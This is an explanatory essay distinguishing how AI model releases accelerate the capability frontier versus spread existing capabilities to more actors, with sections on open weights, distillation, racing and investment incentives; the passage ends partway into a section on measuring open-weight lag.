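# Accelerating the AI frontier versus spreading existing capabilities to more actors

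## What are the two effects of a release?

Releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model can have two effects, acceleration and diffusion. Acceleration means that a capability first exists anywhere in the world sooner than it otherwise would have. Diffusion means that more actors (individuals, companies, states) can use a capability that already exists. A release can have one or both of these effects, and arguments about releases often fail to distinguish them, especially when the developer lets anyone download the model.

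Economists also use "diffusion" to mean the adoption of a technology by firms and households, but here a capability has spread to an actor once that actor can use it. If a hospital has access to a model for two years before anyone on its staff uses it, the capability reached the hospital at the start of those two years.

### Models, weights and access

A current AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines weights as the mathematical parameters with which a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs the model over huge quantities of data and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. Training is the expensive part, and leading models cost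 hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that anyone who can download the weights therefore obtains the model without the resources needed to develop it from scratch.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if its training data and code stay private. People often call these models "open source", but this is usually wrong because most come without their training code or data, and some, like Meta's Llama models, have restrictive licences. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. CSET's definition of "closed" covers both models that only their developers can access and models that outsiders can use through an online service.

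Bengio and colleagues divide access into finer levels. The most restrictive level includes Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders cannot use at all. At the next levels, people can use Midjourney v7 through a particular application, other companies' software can send requests to Claude 4, and customers can also fine-tune GPT-5, meaning train it further for their own purposes. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 have downloadable weights, and developers of the most open models also publish the data and code. Access widens gradually across these levels, but publishing the weights is an abrupt change because nobody can recall them afterwards.

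### Acceleration and diffusion defined

Let c be a capability, such as finding an unknown flaw in a widely used program and writing working code that exploits it. Let F(c) be the date on which any developer first has a model with that capability, and let A(c,t) be the number of actors able to use it at time t. Acceleration means an earlier F(c), and diffusion means a larger A(c,t) at some date after F(c). On a graph of A(c,t) over time, F(c) is the point where the curve first rises above zero, and diffusion makes the curve climb faster from there.

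Both quantities are differences from a counterfactual, which is what would have happened, and when, without the release. Suppose 50,000 actors can use c in December 2030, and 20,000 could have used it by then without the release. Diffusion on that date is 30,000. If other models would have given the same 50,000 actors c by December 2032, diffusion on that later date is zero, even though the release made a large difference for two years. A figure for diffusion therefore needs a date.

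*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models release decisions by giving each actor a date of first use, when it first has an adequate substitute for the model that a laboratory is withholding. A(c,t) is the number of actors whose date has passed. Substitutes can come from independent development, theft, a rival's release or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one). In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and the scattered population of defenders takes 1.43 years. With the exponential waiting times that the paper assumes, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute after one year of restriction, and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. These rates are assumptions that nobody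 has measured, but in general a release adds most for whoever would have waited longest. Sometimes that is a volunteer who maintains public software. It may also be an opportunistic criminal with no other route to the capability, who in Commey's model gains nearly all of it from the release.

Diffusion can bring benefits as well as harm, and much of the case for open weights is a case for diffusion. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefits including more competition for a few rich firms, access for developing regions that would otherwise have none, and more people with influence over how AI develops. Bengio and colleagues accept benefits of this sort but describe a harm that comes from the same wider access, since open weights also let more actors use existing capabilities maliciously without oversight.

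It is hard to count who is "able to use" a capability. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the availability of a model from access to it, which also depends on computing resources, technical skill and how useful the released parts are for the task. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least $200,000 worth of processors at the prices the paper used. A student who downloads those weights onto a laptop has not joined A(c,t) in any useful sense, unless the student can rent the hardware or find someone who hosts the model. Small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer, but they were less capable. A(c,t) also gives every actor equal weight, whether a teenager or an intelligence service.

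Capabilities also spread without a release. Training grows more efficient every year, so a given level of performance costs less and more actors can reach it on their own. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls this the access effect. It also describes a performance effect, in which the largest spenders get more for the same money and reach new levels of performance. The number of actors with a given capability would rise even if every developer kept its weights private, and the effect of a release is what it adds to that rise.

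### An older pair of terms from arms control

Arms control has a similar distinction. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an overview by the Federation of American Scientists, uses "horizontal proliferation" for the spread of nuclear weapons to countries that lack them and "vertical proliferation" for the qualitative improvement of existing stockpiles. Horizontal proliferation corresponds closely to diffusion.

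Vertical proliferation fits acceleration less well. *The Other Proliferation*, by the American diplomat Richard Haass in Project Syndicate, uses the term for increases in the quality or quantity of the nine nuclear states' arsenals. A state that builds 200 more warheads of an old design has proliferated vertically without creating a new capability. North Korea's progress towards accurate long-range missiles is also vertical, although other countries had such missiles decades ago. Acceleration in AI is narrower, because it concerns only the first appearance of a capability anywhere. A laboratory does not move F(c) by doubling the number of copies of its model it can run, or by catching up with a rival.

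AI also differs from the bomb, which a country either has or does not have. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes risky AI capabilities as spreading gradually from the major laboratories to the wider population, by several technical routes at once. One idea in Haass's column does carry over to AI. He argues that the growth of North Korea's arsenal feeds public pressure in South Korea for a bomb of its own, so vertical proliferation can lead to horizontal proliferation. The central question about open weights and acceleration is whether a similar link runs in the opposite direction for AI, from the spread of existing capabilities to the development of new ones.

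### Training a model and releasing it

Bengio and colleagues define a release as making a *trained* model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own systems. A trained model already has its capabilities, so if c is one of them, F(c) is in the past by the time of the release, and the release cannot change it. For the capabilities a model already has, release is therefore purely diffusion.

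Commey's paper also starts with a laboratory that "already has" its model and must decide what to do with it. According to the paper, release has two effects. It narrows the gap between well-resourced and constrained actors, and it increases the total capability in circulation. Both effects are aspects of diffusion.

A release can accelerate the arrival of capabilities that no model yet has. Call one of these d. If outsiders study, modify or use the released model in their own research, F(d) may come sooner. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes this connection, warning that the spread of systems able to assist AI research increases the number of actors who can do frontier development. There is no sharp line between spreading an existing capability and accelerating a new one, because outsiders sometimes get a released model to do things that its developer never saw it do. If a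 cleverer prompt was enough, the model already had the capability and the release spread it. If they needed substantial further training, it is more natural to say that they made a new model with a new capability, and that the release may well have brought its date forward.

There is an exception if a developer trains a model only because it plans to release it. The plan then causes the training, which may make F(c) earlier. This counts as acceleration only if the developer would otherwise have trained the model later or never, and if the model is the first anywhere with the capability. A model that arrives months after a rival's does not change F(c), whatever its makers' motives. Even when both conditions hold, the expectation of release causes the acceleration. Cancelling the release after training keeps the capability from spreading but does not delay F(c), whereas a ban announced two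 years earlier might have delayed it. Commey's paper leaves out the development stage and points to work by Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, who model a research race in which the players choose how open to be during development.

The exception also applies to closed models. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model presumably does so to sell access to it. The prospect of a paid service therefore encourages earlier training in the same way, and perhaps more strongly, because the service brings in revenue directly. An expected open release may even have the opposite effect. CSET notes that customers may choose free open models over paid closed ones, which would reduce closed developers' income and weaken their incentive to invest in costly research.

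### Three frontiers

The common claim that a release "advances the frontier" can mean at least three things. *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo from the American think tank Third Way, applies the label to the models that represent the state of the art at a given moment, of which there were seven at the time of writing, and stresses that the set keeps changing. This definition leaves open which models to compare. The frontier could be the best of all existing models, including unreleased ones; the best the public can use, whether through a service or by download; or the best whose weights anyone can download.

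Each of these groups contains the next, so the frontier of all models is never behind the public frontier, which is never behind the open-weight frontier. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) estimated that open-weight models were "only a few months" behind the leading closed models, while Bengio and colleagues estimated just under a year. It is much harder for outsiders to know how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones.

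A release accelerates AI, in the sense of an earlier F(c), only if it moves the frontier of all models. When the public frontier moves, others can use a capability that one or a few laboratories already had. This is diffusion, even if the capability looks new to outsiders. When only the open-weight frontier moves, anyone with the hardware can own and alter a capability that customers could already rent. A model can be near all three frontiers and make little difference to any of them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model trailed the company's closed frontier model by 1.2 percentage points on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other developers' open-weight models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b.

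The ambiguity has confused real disputes. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company's founders expected AI to have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. In a LessWrong discussion of the statement, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not at the actual front, to avoid accelerating a race. Yet when its model Claude came out, it appeared to be better than anything the public could use. The commenter suggested that perhaps Claude was ahead of the public state of the art but not of models that other laboratories held privately. If so, the release advanced the public frontier but not the frontier of all models. It could still have accelerated a race, since rivals react to what they can see, but the concern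 would then be about later capabilities rather than the ones Claude had.

### Four cases

The table uses invented dates to illustrate the differences. In the first three rows, a company called Aster is the first anywhere to train a model with capability c. In the last row, its competitor Birch is first.

| Case | Training ends | Release | F(c) | Frontier that moves on release | Who gains c on release |
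|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aster keeps its model inside the lab | January 2030 | None | January 2030 | None | Nobody |
| Aster sells its closed model as a service | January 2030 | April 2030 | January 2030 | Public | Customers whom Aster accepts |
| Birch publishes weights months behind Aster's service | October 2030 | November 2030 | January 2030 | Open-weight | People with hardware whom the service did not reach |
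| Birch reaches c first and publishes the weights | January 2030 | February 2030 | January 2030 | Public and open-weight | Anyone with the hardware |

While Aster keeps the model to itself, A(c,t) stays at one until another developer catches up or somebody steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Without a release, there are no release effects, but acceleration may already be under way because Aster's engineers can use the model to help build its successor. Someone who watches only public launches would miss this acceleration.

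If Aster starts selling access in April, A(c,t) may rise from one actor to several million. Newspapers will probably report April as the month in which AI learned to do c, although it could already do c in January. A cheap closed service can spread a capability to more actors than open weights that need $200,000 of processors to run. With a closed service, though, Aster can monitor its customers, refuse some of them, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong.

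Birch releases its weights in November 2030, ten months after F(c) and seven months after Aster's service, so the release does not bring F(c) forward. It does spread c to people whom Aster had banned or did not serve, organisations that cannot send their data to an outside company, and anyone who wants a version with the safeguards removed. How much of this diffusion to credit to Birch depends on when someone else would have published equally capable weights. If a third company was going to do so in February 2031, Birch gave these people c three months early. If nobody was, the effect lasts far longer.

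The last case is the one that most worries critics of open weights and most attracts some of their advocates. One month after c first exists, everyone with the hardware has it permanently, so no company, alone or with its approved customers, has c to itself for longer than that. F(c) is still January 2030, because that is when training ended. If Aster would have reached c in June without Birch's model, then Birch's training brought F(c) forward by five months. Those months count as an effect of the release only if Birch trained the model in order to publish it. The release in February can change F only for capabilities that nobody has yet. It could do so because every laboratory in the world, including Aster, can then study how Birch's model works.

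## How can an open-weight release bring new capabilities forward?

An open-weight release can bring new capabilities forward only through its effect on later models, because the released model's capabilities already exist. The capabilities of later models depend largely on how much their developers spend on training and how much performance they get for that money, and a release can change either.

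### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, examined the common intuition that AI firms with little data would catch up with firms that have a lot if systems could learn from less data. They modeled a system's performance as a function f(d) of the amount of training data d, and assumed that more data always helps but eventually brings diminishing returns. A more efficient technique then has the same effect as giving every firm more data, so performance becomes f(g(d)), where g(d) is greater than d.

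A developer can therefore reach any given performance with less data (the access effect), and a developer whose data stays the same gets better performance (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against data, the access effect is the distance the curve moves left, and the performance effect is the distance the same shift moves it up. The intuition was only partly right, since data-rich firms improve too. They may also earn more from the improvement because they have more customers.

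*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, applies the idea to compute, the processing power that goes into training. A developer invests i dollars. The function f_h converts the dollars into a number of operations, depending on the price of hardware, and f_a converts the operations into performance p, depending on the quality of the algorithms:

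p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. This fall in price is the access effect. Someone who still spent $1,000 in 2021 could train a better classifier, which is the performance effect.

An example shows how the two effects relate to acceleration and diffusion. Suppose p = log10(i × e), where e is efficiency, and a capability c requires p = 9.5. Three developers have fixed budgets, and efficiency starts at 1 and improves tenfold twice.

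| Budget | p at e = 1 | p at e = 10 | p at e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| $100 million | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| $1 billion | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Cost of reaching 9.5 | $3.2 billion | $320 million | $32 million |

At first nobody can afford c. After one tenfold gain the $1 billion developer has it, and F(c) is the date this happens. The next gain gives c to the $100 million developer as well, so A(c,t) rises from one to two. By then the $1 billion developer is at 11 and has whatever new capabilities lie between 10 and 11. The $10 million developer, at 9, still lacks c. Each gain both spreads an old capability and creates new ones, and the biggest spender always gets the new ones first. Bringing the first tenfold gain forward by six months brings F(c) forward by six months.

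The logarithm in the example has some empirical support. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites research that extracted a general capability scale from many benchmarks and found it roughly linear in the logarithm of compute. Whether developers converge depends heavily on the scale used. In the table, the richest developer stays two points ahead of the poorest however efficient training becomes, and in reality its budget would probably grow faster too, which would widen the gap. On a test with a maximum score of 100%, everyone ends up near the top. Fogelson and colleagues prove that developers converge on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, provided that it grows smoothly enough, they converge only if it rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. An engineer who wants an AI to complete one-hour tasks correctly will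 eventually find cheap and expensive models equally good, but will still prefer the expensive one when the goal is to complete the longest task possible.

### Publishing a method and publishing weights

Suppose the $100 million developer alone discovers the second tenfold gain, while everyone else is still at e = 10. It trains a model with p = 10, level with the $1 billion developer's. If it publishes only the weights, everyone can have that model. The $10 million developer moves from 8 to 10 and needs only a download and some hardware, but the $1 billion developer gains nothing because it already has a model that good. If it publishes only the method, every developer can use the tenfold gain in its own training. The $10 million developer then gets only to 9, but the $1 billion developer can train a model with p = 11, which has capabilities that nobody had before.

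DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, publishes technical papers along with its weights. Even a release without a paper reveals part of the method, because people need to know the model's architecture to run the weights, though it doesn't reveal the training procedure. Other developers can also continue training from the released weights. But the largest developers would learn nearly as much if a laboratory published the paper and withheld the weights, so some of the acceleration that people attribute to open weights comes from the paper.

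The example also assumes that a method multiplies everyone's efficiency by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of several designs at different scales. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as an older design at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one that needed more compute. By their extrapolation, the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help more at larger scales. A published method might therefore make the $1 billion developer ten times as efficient, a gain of one point, and the $10 million developer three times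 as efficient, a gain of half a point. The extrapolation is long, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters.

Shared methods have also had a limited effect at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Methods that spread across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective over that period, while spending and hardware increased the compute in the top-scoring models nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Methods mattered far more at lower performance levels, where the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold.

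These figures probably understate the contribution of shared methods somewhat. The regression assumes that a method gives the same factor of improvement at every scale, so it may attribute to compute some gains from methods that help only at large scale. But open-weight releases can account for only part of the 7.5, since methods also spread through papers published without weights and through researchers who change jobs.

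An open-weight release can speed later progress in at least five ways. Leading laboratories can copy its methods, outsiders can build on the weights, rivals can learn that something is possible, researchers can use the model to train other models or as a research tool, and a narrower gap between developers can make them all race harder. A release can also slow progress by making investment in AI less profitable.

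### Leading laboratories copy the methods

DeepSeek has published two methods that people often mention in this debate. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the information a model keeps in memory about text it has already processed, so long texts take up less memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. The model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so the developer does not have to train a second model to predict what score to expect. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites both methods as evidence that laboratories with relatively little compute have talented researchers.

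The largest spenders gain most from this channel, for the reason the table shows. Meta is one of them, and days after the release of R1 in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said of DeepSeek, "They have advances that we will hope to implement in our systems" (Fortune, 2025).

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei predicted that American and Chinese laboratories would soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency gains they had not already found to training runs costing billions of dollars. He argued that companies spend everything they save on a better model because a smarter model is worth so much, which is the performance effect in its strongest form. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

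Amodei's numbers allow a rough estimate of the acceleration. He writes that frontier companies frequently find improvements that make compute about 1.2 times as effective, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. He guesses that all improvements together cut the cost of a given performance about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain that a leading company lacked equals six months of efficiency progress, and a 1.2-fold gain about seven weeks. Both figures are upper limits on the acceleration, because leading companies also increase their spending, which would have brought the same progress sooner, and because they might have found the method themselves a few weeks later. Amodei thought the second reason applied to DeepSeek. He judged its V3 model, the basis for R1, to be roughly on the existing cost trend, and expected American companies to match it through their own discoveries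 rather than by copying.

Zuckerberg and Amodei were both making predictions. Developers of closed models now publish very little about their training methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of DeepSeek's work ended up in later models.

### Outsiders build on the weights

A researcher who cannot afford to train a large model can download one and start experimenting. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Mahyar Habibi (2025) looked for this effect after Meta made LLaMA available to researchers in February 2023. He compared weekly activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code, between about 6,400 people who had contributed code to papers on language models and about 4,800 contributors to popular software projects unrelated to AI. Activity among the language-model researchers dropped in the first week, perhaps because they were trying out the new model, and then rose. He estimates the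 increase at 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period.

It is hard to be sure that LLaMA caused this increase. Early 2023 was a frantic time in the field, activity was already rising a little faster among the language-model researchers before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA. When Habibi looked only at the days before GPT-4, the increase was smaller but still substantial. He had no data on who used LLaMA, and he presents the result as evidence that a release can stimulate research, not as a measurement of how much.

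Academics seem to gain most. Public code contributions rose among academic researchers but showed no notable change among those in industry. Habibi also explains that extra research would matter more than a better tool, because the technology improves only once if researchers merely swap an older open model for LLaMA, but may keep improving faster if the release leads them to do more research.

Outsiders' work on open-weight models does not necessarily advance the frontier. Habibi mentions two models that outsiders built on LLaMA, MathCoder and WizardCoder, which by their developers' figures came close to GPT-4 or slightly beat it on one mathematics test and one programming test. That is impressive for small teams, but GPT-4 already had most of those capabilities. Outsiders can bring F forward if they reach a new capability first in a narrow field, or if a leading laboratory applies their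 published work with a thousand times the compute. GitHub activity does not show how often either happens.

### Rivals learn that something is possible

Epoch AI suggests that once one AI laboratory achieves a breakthrough, others know that the effort is worthwhile and devote substantial resources to repeating it. In one of its examples, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design, and RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The other example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, meaning a model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute.

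Neither example involved open weights. OpenAI never published o1's weights, and the RoseTTAFold team worked before the details of AlphaFold 2 were public. A convincing demonstration is enough, and a closed service or even an announcement can provide one. An open release adds better evidence of how little computation a capability requires. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many, though with much less confidence.

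Well-funded followers gain most here, because they can act on the news at once. The laboratory that made the breakthrough learns little from seeing others repeat it, so the channel mostly shortens the followers' lag behind the leader. It moves the frontier only if one of them goes on to overtake the leader. Amodei describes R1 as essentially a replication of o1. He says several companies could produce similar models because this kind of training was new and still cheap, and he expected that to end quickly as spending rose.

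### Researchers use the model as a teacher or a tool

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer skip part of the work of training. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After distillation, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9%.

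The student models are worse than the teacher, and the smallest are much worse, so distillation mainly spreads existing capabilities. It can help advance the frontier if a developer uses it as a cheap starting point and then goes further. But Epoch AI points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which the developer still has to pay for.

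Laboratories with little compute gain most from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and they can do it without open weights. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its closed model Claude. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what DeepSeek needed for its distillation of R1. A closed developer can limit distillation by banning suspicious customers or withholding its best model, but nobody can prevent it once a model's weights are public.

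A model can also help with AI research directly, by writing code, running experiments or suggesting ideas. Pilz, Heim and Brown expected this to favour the leaders if models became good enough at it, because leaders have both the best models and the most hardware to run them on. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the leaders' gains from running more of the best AIs on their own research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier adds little for a company that already has a better one in-house, but it may be very useful to a university group with no other model whose internals it can examine.

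### Can laboratories with less compute take the lead?

Several of these channels depend on followers, so they accelerate AI only if the followers get ahead of the leaders or the leaders adopt the followers' work. Epoch AI considers in its essay whether followers can get ahead. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower could make up for a tenfold gap by innovating, replicating the leaders' innovations or distilling their models. But the technique would have to help the follower much more than the leader, because the gap stays tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

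Of these, only innovation could put a follower ahead of the leaders. A shortage of compute encourages efficient design, and small training runs make it easier to try risky ideas. But AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, and richer ones can run more of them. Some ideas also work only at a scale that followers cannot reach. Leading laboratories pay better too. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Epoch AI notes that modern language models, the laws relating compute to performance, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, and it expects rich laboratories to keep innovating at least as fast as poor ones.

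Knowledge flows both ways between leaders and followers, which makes replication a less powerful way to catch up. Leaders read academic papers and study open models. Researchers leave OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, and others leave universities for OpenAI. Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method the day it appeared would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would hardly do if copying could replace their own research. Epoch AI acknowledges that innovation economists seem to consider spillovers between firms important, but doubts that these spillovers are strong enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute. One estimate it cites is that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when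 other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%.

Distillation clearly favours the followers, since a leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, and by far more for a narrow skill such as solving mathematics problems. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, thanks to a process that included distillation. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is patchy, and distilled models often do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

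The essay concludes that these methods together probably do not make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, although a big algorithmic surprise could change that. If this is right, open releases from laboratories with less compute accelerate AI mostly because the leaders learn from them. Ideas flow both ways between leaders and followers, which helps keep followers behind but also means that a discovery at DeepSeek could reach a company with enough compute to do something new with it.

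### A narrower lead and harder racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried less about the spread of knowledge than about its effect on competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom was thinking of the final stage before superintelligent AI, when the leader might need six months to build and test a way of controlling its system. A leader that is two years ahead can take that time, but one that is only a few weeks ahead has to either skip the work or let someone less careful overtake it. Likewise, a leader with close rivals cannot accept a safety measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower.

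This argument is mainly about safety, but it also implies that the next capability arrives sooner, because a developer that would have paused no longer does. This happens even if no one learns anything from the release, as long as the leading developer feels less secure.

Bostrom suggested that a laboratory might avoid this problem by being open early and closed later, since knowledge published long before the critical period would probably have spread by then anyway. But a laboratory that keeps the option of closing cannot credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing is one of the main reasons for wanting openness. He also thought that sharing might reduce racing if it made developers confident that they would benefit from AI even if somebody else built it first.

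The best-known evidence for racing is a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after DeepSeek released R1. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes him as calling it invigorating to have a new competitor and adding, "we will pull up some releases." If OpenAI only launched finished models earlier, the public frontier moved but F(c) did not. The remark is evidence of acceleration only if OpenAI also trained its next models sooner, which Altman did not say.

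Meta's spending is at least consistent with a race. The company had planned to invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and CNBC Africa reported that Zuckerberg would not slow down in response to DeepSeek. A year later, Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* that Meta planned capital spending of up to $135 billion for 2026 as it tried to catch up with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Those three companies keep their leading models closed, so Meta had plenty of reason to race even without open-weight releases.

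Closer rivals may not make a company try harder. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models the timing of AI releases as a preemption game, in which each firm wants to move before the others. In this model, a firm whose rivals keep pace with it prefers to jump ahead or fall back rather than stay level. An open-weight release that narrows the gap might therefore lead one company to speed up, which brings new capabilities forward, and another to give up on the frontier, which may delay them.

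### Which laboratories choose to open their models

The size of these effects depends on who publishes. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory decides whether to open its model and cares only about its position relative to its best rival. Laboratory i starts at position d_i. If it opens its model, it gains δ_i from outside contributions, a better reputation and easier recruitment, and each rival j gains Δ_ij from studying and building on the model. Laboratory i opens its model if δ_i is greater than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position.

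Suppose Aster, from the earlier example, is at position 10 and Birch is at 6. If Birch opens its model, it gains 1.5 and Aster gains 0.5. Birch's deficit shrinks from 4 to 3, so it publishes. If Aster opens its more advanced model, it gains 1 but Birch gains 3. Aster's lead would shrink from 4 to 2, so it stays closed. This fits what Mladenovic and colleagues conclude, that laboratories far behind have the most reason to publish because the leaders learn little from their models.

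Birch's release still moves the frontier from 10 to 10.5. But Birch would not have published if Aster stood to gain more than 1.5, so in this model a laboratory's own gain limits how much its release can help its best rival. The releases that actually happen should therefore be among those that accelerate the frontier less. If Aster's model had been open, Birch would have risen to 9, a large gain for Birch but still below the frontier.

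Habibi's data fit the pattern. Among 86 models, a lead of 10 percentage points over the best open model on a common benchmark was associated with a 10–11 percentage point lower chance of open release. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 20 percentage points more likely than other companies to release a model openly, other things being equal. Habibi's explanation, which has little to do with the race, is that they have many products that a better model would improve. Such a company may accept helping its rivals in exchange for faster progress in a technology it uses everywhere. In his theory, companies with a middling share of the possible applications are the most likely to release models openly, because small ones need the revenue from a closed model and dominant ones have enough resources that outside help makes little difference.

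Mladenovic and colleagues model each laboratory's internal progress as fixed, but a laboratory may invest less if it expects its rivals to give their models away.

### Weaker incentives to invest

Bostrom traces this objection to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in 1942 that monopolies raise prices for a while, but their profits also pay for innovation. A company that cannot charge for a new idea has less reason to look for one. If a law or professional norm forced AI developers to be open, they might therefore spend less on research, and new capabilities could arrive later.

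*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) considers a deal between a company with a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model to a particular field. If the model is closed, the two can share the specialist's revenue. If it is open, the company receives only a gain in reputation, equal to the model's performance multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. When that constant is close to zero, the company has almost no reason to pay for a better model.

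Bostrom thought that openness was more likely to speed progress when a laboratory chose it than when a rule required it, because a voluntary choice does not take away profit that the laboratory wanted to keep. Even so, he cites a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul (2003) in which philanthropic innovation can reduce growth, because the free product drives out more commercial research than it replaces. Open weights could have this effect through the lost sales that CSET describes.

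Firms have several reasons to do research even without a monopoly. Bostrom mentions that a firm has to do its own research to understand other people's, that it has a head start while others copy its idea, and that it can attract talented researchers by letting them publish. It may also own something that becomes more valuable as a result. Habibi reports that Zuckerberg did not expect much near-term revenue from LLaMA but wanted to build generative AI into every Meta product.

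Bostrom concluded that voluntary openness about basic research and general techniques would probably accelerate AI a little, and that the effect of compulsory openness was ambiguous. He expected marginal changes in openness to have at most a modest effect on speed, and thought it mattered more that openness would tighten the race. He was writing about source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, before the weights of large language models were the main thing to publish, and his conclusion applies better to methods than to weights. A paper on a new training method lets the companies that spend the most do something new and still have a product to sell. Those companies learn less from free weights, which also compete directly with their products. Releasing weights therefore changes both the case for acceleration and Schumpeter's objection to it.

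So far there is little sign of the lost investment. Meta's planned spending roughly doubled in the year after R1's release, and Amodei's account of why companies spend their efficiency savings on smarter models suggests that others would do the same. Such figures don't show what the companies would have spent without free competitors, and a few years of lower profits might still change their plans.

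## How soon do capabilities reach open weights, and who can use them?

Acceleration is hard to measure because nobody can observe when a capability would have appeared without a particular release. Diffusion is easier to measure, since the release dates of closed and open-weight models are public and anyone with enough hardware or money can run the same tests on both. The usual measure is the lag between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

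### Computing a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high to the publication of the open model's weights.

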